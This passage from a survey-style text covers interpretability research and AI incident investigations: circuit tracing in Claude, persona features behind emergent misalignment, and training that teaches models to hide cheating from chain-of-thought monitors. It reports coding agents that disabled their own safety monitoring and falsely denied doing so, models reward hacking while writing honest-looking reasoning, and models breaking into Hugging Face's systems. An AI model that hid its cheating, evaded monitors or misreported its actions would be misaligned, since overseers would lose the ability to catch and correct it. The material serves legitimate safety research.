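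Ethics explained only part of the model's behavior. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email was for the company's board, but in only 23% when it was for a regulator and 11% when it was for landlords. Singh and colleagues concluded that the recipient's financial stake mattered. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed several other motives, so testing one factor at a time would have missed this effect.

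The written reasoning was useful for deciding what to test but was a poor guide to which motive mattered most. The experiments are also limited because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to know exactly what a change to the prompt affects. Deleting passages about human rights, for instance, might also make the legal problems seem less serious.

Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Suppose a model earns one point for passing a test and loses one point if its reasoning mentions cheating. If it can't pass honestly, it gets zero for an honest attempt, zero for cheating and mentioning it, and one point for cheating without mentioning it, so training will tend to favour the last option.

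*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model that Google released, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

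Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Google therefore had stronger evidence for the cause than OpenAI had for the goblins, because it could compare training with and without the suspected pressure. The result still comes from only one small run, and it does not show how the model came to leave the cheating out. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

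OpenAI had already published a warning similar to Google's finding around the time it released its o3 model in 2025, according to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay critical of the company. OpenAI had found that if developers reward a model for cheating but punish it for reasoning openly about it, the model learns to cheat in ways that monitors miss. Some of o3's own written reasoning was very strange, with lines such as "I'm going insane. Let's step back." The essay suggests that the same kind of pressure may have caused this, but OpenAI has never explained it.

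A model can learn to leave its cheating out of its reasoning even when nobody punishes it for admitting that it cheats. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an earlier study of cheating using openly available models. The training included a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In a typical version, developers subtract β log(p/p₀) from the reward, where p is the probability the model now gives to its text, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

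A plausible reason is that the models were already likely to produce honest-sounding reasoning before training, so keeping it required less change than learning to discuss the cheating would have. If that's right, a developer could make a model's reasoning misleading without ever grading that reasoning.

Anthropic, like Google, has put pressure on written reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) warns that such accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. If developers use a model's reasoning to start training its successors, they may also partly inherit its habit of leaving things out, much as GPT-5.5 could pick up the habit of mentioning goblins from reused answers. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in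 its risk assessment, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

Developers may not know how much a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this control did not exist yet.

### Incidents without a full explanation

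In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in the first, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Earlier, while searching old messages in Slack, a workplace chat app, the agent had been told not to send any, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not done so.

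Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them, so OpenAI knew the reasons the agents had given themselves. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

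The two possibilities should lead to different behaviour in other situations. An agent that takes instructions too literally should switch off other automatic messages, such as a notice that a backup has finished, about as readily as it switches off the monitor. An agent with a tendency to evade monitoring should switch off the monitor more often, even when the instructions give it little excuse. Investigators could vary the task and count how often the agent does each, as Singh and colleagues did with the funding email. ABC News reports that OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. Even a clear result wouldn't explain how training produced the tendency. The false denial would also need a separate explanation, because taking instructions too literally doesn't obviously account for it.

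OpenAI learned more about the training behind an incident in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had then reinforced the cheating. The company concluded only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

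Soon after OpenAI admitted its models' role, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, called for independent researchers to lead investigations into the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's questions include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

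To answer them, investigators would need to interview staff, read complete records of what the agents did and run the models in similar situations. METR also wants them to be able to search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour, which is roughly how OpenAI found the source of the goblin mentions. For the most thorough investigations, it recommends removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. The goblin investigation did not include this kind of test, which would require training models again. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

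METR and Redwood Research later investigated the Hugging Face incident and published their own report in August. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

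## How Claude adds two numbers and plans a rhyme

Tracing a habit back to a reward doesn't explain how the finished model computes its answers. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for working this out one prompt at a time. In this research, a circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

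### A substitute for the neurons

Since most neurons have no single meaning, a diagram of how they affect one another would be nearly unreadable. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features, but it takes the neurons' input and approximates their output. It is trained to minimise Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS, where y is what the neurons in one layer add to the residual stream, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of y, and the sum runs over all the layers. S is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

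"Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. This makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed that chain into features in the first layer. But if the original model goes through all seven steps, the shorter explanation misdescribes it.

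The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its imitation was noticeably imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer test model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same about half the time, on a set of tokens that excluded the easiest ones.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers patch the substitute in two ways. They copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed, and they add an error term wherever the features' output differs from the neurons'. The patched substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model. The patches guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features and the neurons work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the patched substitute to an approximation of a curve around one point, which can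 be exact at that point and badly wrong further away.

### Drawing and pruning the graph

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what affected what as the model produced one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of a link is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target.

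Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 1. If a feature for naming capitals contributes another 0.6 and an error term subtracts 0.2, the total is 1.4, and the "Austin" feature activates if its threshold is below that. The contributions can be added this way only because the attention patterns are fixed.

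Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. To prune it, the researchers score each node by its total influence on the output through direct and indirect paths. If a matrix *M* holds the strengths of the direct links, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, then *M*² gives the influence along two-step paths, *M*³ along three-step paths, and so on. They add up all these powers and drop the nodes with the lowest scores. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

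Hundreds of nodes can still remain. Researchers read texts that activate each feature, label the feature, and group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

The finished graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, usually by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups in their case studies before measuring these effects.

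### 36 + 59

The clearest example begins with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 straight away, without writing out any steps. It might have memorised the answer, or it might add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph instead shows separate paths running side by side:

| Step | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the second number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
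| Combine it with the first | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together their results activate features for a sum ending in 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues' fuller diagram also has a third path, of intermediate precision.

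The middle row contains what the researchers call lookup-table features. They work like entries in a memorised addition table, and a short argument shows why the model needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Let *u*(*x*) be what the first number contributes and *v*(*y*) what the second contributes. Then

[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)].

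A feature that adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is above a threshold can't detect sums in general. To detect a sum of 5, it should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the feature would also be active for at least one of them. The model therefore needs a step between the two numbers and the feature that detects their sum.

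The interventions mostly support the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, while the path for the rough size stayed largely intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which keeps the 9 at the front and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the rough size weakened that path and left the last digit unchanged.

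By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits, which seems right. The experiments are good evidence that the paths are separate, but no one could calculate from the graph what the model would answer after the suppression.

### What the model says about its method

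Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the new wording had not made the model switch to the schoolbook method. Its account was partly right, because it does look up 6 + 9. But the graph shows that it estimated the rough size of the sum instead of carrying the 1.

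Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, offers a plausible reason. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Nothing in training required its explanations to match its method.

The same gap can appear in longer written reasoning. When a problem involved the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If the user gave a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it, choosing intermediate values that would lead to that answer. The backward reasoning is stronger evidence of a gap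 than the missing calculation, because signs of it appeared in the graph. The missing calculation may have happened undetected, since circuit tracing misses much of what a model computes.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a memorised link between the two cities or by first identifying the state. The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses both methods.

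Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, traced the answer "Sacramento", and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Memorised links between cities would not explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some required stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

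### Choosing a rhyme in advance

For the rhyme, the researchers gave the model a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write most of that line without regard to the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

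To test whether the model used those features to plan, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other position they tried. They also traced the word "like" in the middle of the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for making comparisons, so the model was choosing words that would lead up to its ending.

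To test this more widely, Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This result is weaker evidence than the first experiment because it doesn't show that the model would have planned anything without the intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

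### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these are success stories. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one cause of failure. They feed into other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one test, the researchers wrote a request for a malicious program in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell from the graph what had led to the refusal.

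The graphs also don't explain attention. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at the word "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than to any other. Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and left out the step of recognising 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

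Anthropic's summary says that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues give a slightly more optimistic estimate of one to two hours for the overall picture, plus time for checks. At two hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year of full-time work.

The graphs are also more reliable across a few layers than across many. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs assigned to pairs of features with the effect of removing one feature of each pair from the original model, and found a fairly good correlation of 0.72. But when they changed something in both the original model and the substitute, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged considerably after many layers.

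### Improvements since 2025

Anthropic's researchers addressed the attention problem within four months, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). An attention head scores two positions by multiplying numbers from one with numbers from the other. The researchers rewrote the activations at each position as a sum of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally text, important pairs combined features at the second "Aunt" with a feature at "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature's influence on the relevant heads, the model suggested generic names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice.

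The improvement has drawbacks. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to consider. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored the other positions. And to keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, so effects passing through the neurons no longer add up as simply.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now use circuit tracing. Anthropic released open-source tools and demonstrated them on small models from Google and Meta. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. In 2026 the site added graphs with interpretable attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit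 Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The announcement used the Dallas question as its example. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that handles images, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit.

Anthropic has also used the method on a frontier model. In February 2026, it listed attribution graphs among the "practical tools" it had tried in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Outside researchers are limited to much smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) described *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* as the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far, and its biggest model had 14 billion weights. They attribute this limit to a lack of public transcoders for large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see a gap between what models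 can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen.

### From one rhyme to other models

At first, it was hard to check whether the rhyme result holds for other models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that the evidence was a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce. They used a simpler test that needs no transcoder. For instance, they took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. In nearly all of the 23 open models they tested, which had 1 billion to 32 billion weights, the model then produced the intended rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed at all.

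To test whether the models also chose earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues took finished second lines, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply the missing word. Even with no first line to rhyme with, the model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the words in the middle of the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

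Hanna and Ameisen were more sceptical. They traced couplets in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and found that information about the rhyme does carry over from the first line. But the models mostly used it near the end of the second line, which is what Anthropic's researchers had originally expected of Claude. Hanna and Ameisen then pushed the models towards a new rhyme and compared the resulting lines with the original ones. With the push still in place, the models were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the new line than from the original.

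The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the rhyme when it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so even a slight bias would show. The planned rhyme probably has only a weak effect on the middle of the line in these models.

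The Qwen models did plan in a simpler case. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job. In the 14-billion-weight model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and helped to produce "an". But this circuit differed from the one for couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen concluded that models learn to plan task by task rather than as one general ability. An explanation of how a model plans a rhyme is therefore a poor guide to whether or how it plans in other tasks.

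### What one prompt can show

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". The Dallas experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine two facts internally, but not that it usually does so when a question requires it.

The addition circuit generalizes furthest beyond its original prompt. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict its year of publication. If the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, volume 36 came out in 1995, so the model again has to add 36 and 59. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature does the same job there. This is close to a held-out prediction, because they had identified the feature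 on a plain sum and the reference didn't look like one.

Researchers can also check addition unusually thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues recorded what the features did on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which exposed mistakes in how they had labeled them. For example, after looking at ordinary texts, they had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. No complete list of cases exists for refusals or deception, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to catch.

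Features may also be too narrow for an explanation of one prompt to apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders, which reproduce the model more accurately, tended to have even narrower features.

Researchers also cannot assume that a model handles the three-quarters of prompts where tracing failed the same way it handles the quarter where tracing succeeded. The successes came mainly from cases where attention was not central and the error terms were not too large. This matters most when researchers are looking for a harmful mechanism, because one good trace can establish that it exists but even a hundred clean ones cannot rule it out. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their method found no problem in a model, this should only slightly reduce suspicion that the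 model was dangerous.

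## Predicting behaviour from what is inside the model

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more broadly. A scaling law could not have forecast this result, just as it could not have forecast the goblins.

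In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An AI grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Insecure code is only one trigger. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on separate sets of wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect can be large even in small models, and Wang and colleagues cite one with 14 billion weights whose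 answers were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also saw the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so it could hardly have taught the model a whole villainous character. The researchers suspected that the character was already in the model before this training.

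### The toxic persona feature

To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features. They measured how active each feature was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 candidates based on the increase. They then steered the model with each candidate and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The strongest feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a role. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Most of the other nine features involved sarcasm or fiction.

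Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with all their other habits. As an invented example, suppose a model starts out treating a careful assistant as 10,000 times more likely than a villain to be speaking, and a villain is ten times more likely than the assistant to write each insecure answer. Each such answer multiplies the odds of a villain by ten, so they are even after four answers and 100 to 1 after six. Real training adjusts weights rather than odds, but the example shows how narrow evidence can change a general assumption about who is speaking.

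An assistant who is careless only about code would fit the same examples just as well, so the explanation also requires that training reach the villain more easily than the careless assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some support, because it identifies the relevant patterns before any misaligned model exists. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models, and steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Confirming that these stories are the source would require training a model without them.

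The toxic persona feature also became more active before behavioural tests detected misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The tests detected misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were incorrect. The feature was already noticeably more active at 5% incorrect answers, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

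This is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems, because the researchers chose the feature for being active in models trained on the same kinds of data. The models trained on 5% bad data may also have been harmless. If so, the feature predicted what more bad data would do but did not reveal a danger that the tests had missed. Better evidence comes from a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which was not used to select the feature. It also scored zero on the main test, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

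Wang and colleagues say their case was relatively easy because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data instead of those questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but a person would have had to recognise it as the important one. The feature also doesn't explain everything about the misaligned models. Steering with it increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model's behaviour.

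Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. As with the goblins, this fix did not require finding the mechanism that caused the problem.

### Forecasting a trait from the training data

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to forecast, before training, how a dataset will affect a particular trait in a model. The method applies to traits that someone has named in advance, such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make things up.

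An automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the average of the activations when the model shows the trait, minus the average when it does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Suppose the trait is evil and the activations are only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) in evil answers and (1, 1) in others. The vector would be (3, 0), so a training example with activations (5, 2) would lie much further in the evil direction than one with (0, 2).

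Anthropic tested the method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the training sets were built to cause bad traits. One contained only wrong answers to maths problems, and training on it surprisingly made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. Anthropic says that the vectors did "a good job" of predicting which datasets would cause which traits, but its summary of the research gives no figure for their accuracy.

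The test on real conversations is more convincing. From LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of people's chats with language models, the researchers selected examples that their method rated high for a trait, examples it rated low, and random examples, and trained a model on each set. Compared with the random examples, the high-rated ones increased the trait and the low-rated ones usually reduced it. This held even after another language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were less obviously related to the trait, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up.

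These were forecasts about new training runs, with a control group, and they revealed things that had not been found by reading the data. A vector for whimsy might have flagged the training examples that helped spread OpenAI's goblins, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

Anthropic also used the vectors to change the effects of training. Subtracting the evil vector from a finished model reduced the trait but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. The added vector already pushed the model towards evil, as fitting the bad data required, so training changed the weights less in that direction. When the researchers stopped adding the vector, the model behaved well, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had barely fallen.

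In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's detailed alignment scores on test questions after narrow fine-tuning, using its activations on the same questions before the fine-tuning.

A persona vector may not work equally well in every situation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on which character it is playing. A vector found while the model was acting as a normal assistant may therefore be less reliable when the model stops acting like one, which is when a warning would be most useful. Anthropic has since identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations associated with helpful, professional behaviour. Monitoring it could at least show when persona vectors need checking.

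### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Researchers can use persona vectors to forecast the effect of training. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether researchers can predict from a trained model's internals how it will treat inputs unlike any in its training data.

They trained 270 tiny transformers, with one to three layers each, to judge strings of brackets. The training strings were consistent with two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, so closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from the left.

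| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | valid | valid | yes |
| `()))` | invalid | invalid | yes |
| `())(` | valid | invalid | no |

Every model judged the familiar kinds of string almost perfectly, so an ordinary test could not show which rule it had learned. On strings like the one in the last row, some models followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Eighteen of the one-layer models instead judged these strings mostly by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

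Li and colleagues then examined the attention heads using only familiar strings. In some models, a head's attention from the end of the string distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. They called this a hierarchical head and predicted that a model with one would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head leaned towards that rule. However, about a third of the models that leaned that way had no such head.

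They also compared this forecast with two others. One used general statistics about attention, such as how concentrated it was, and required no knowledge of nesting. The other used only the model's training settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The scores below give the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

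| Forecast based on | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For someone who had already seen models trained with the same settings, the best forecast ignored the model's internals. The internals helped when the settings were new. Even then, the forecast that required no understanding of the heads was about as accurate as the one that required it.

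Li and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the behaviour. They replaced each model's attention patterns with uniform attention, which gives every earlier position equal weight. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one kind of hierarchical head, as expected, but surprisingly strengthened it in models with another, more common kind. Heads of the more common kind were a good sign that a model followed the nesting rule, even though they worked against it.

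Li and colleagues don't know why such heads develop. The heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or they may be useful on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. The experiment also showed a weakness in ablation as a test. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

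In a second experiment, 79 larger models learned to turn English statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that used the sentence's structure would produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moved the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". The presence of a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary again helped predict which rule a model would follow, with a score of 0.76. This time, ablating such heads made almost no difference in either direction. Li and colleagues therefore present the bracket result as proof that a sign can work against the behaviour it predicts, not as a general rule.

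### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal mechanisms in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They studied a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted whether its answers to unfamiliar inputs would be correct.

In one task used by Huang and colleagues, a model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna", the first of the two names. Earlier research had found that models store whether the answer is the first or the second name, and Huang and colleagues located the activations that hold this information. To check a new sentence, they used a method they call counterfactual simulation, in which they copied those activations into the model's processing of other sentences that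 it was known to complete correctly. If the copied activations encode "first", the model should now pick the first name in each of the other sentences. The more reliably it does so, the more likely it is that the model handled the new sentence correctly.

They compared it with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own output, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from activations at the end of the prompt. These comparisons matter because neither method requires knowing how the model does the task. Then they changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the right answers. As before, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The confidence column shows the best score from several versions of that measure.

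| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range, with a different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

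Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, and on the multiple-choice exams it scored 0.785, below confidence at 0.810. The researchers sensibly attribute the exam result to the range of subjects, from international law to abstract algebra. The only mechanism known to be common to all the subjects concerns the multiple-choice format, so a correct explanation of how a model selects option B is little help in judging whether it knows any law.

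They found a similar limit within the mechanisms themselves. Some activations in early layers strongly and predictably affected the output but were poor predictors of whether an answer would be right. The model probably computes those quantities easily every time, even when it goes on to make a mistake. An accurate explanation of what these activations do therefore can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

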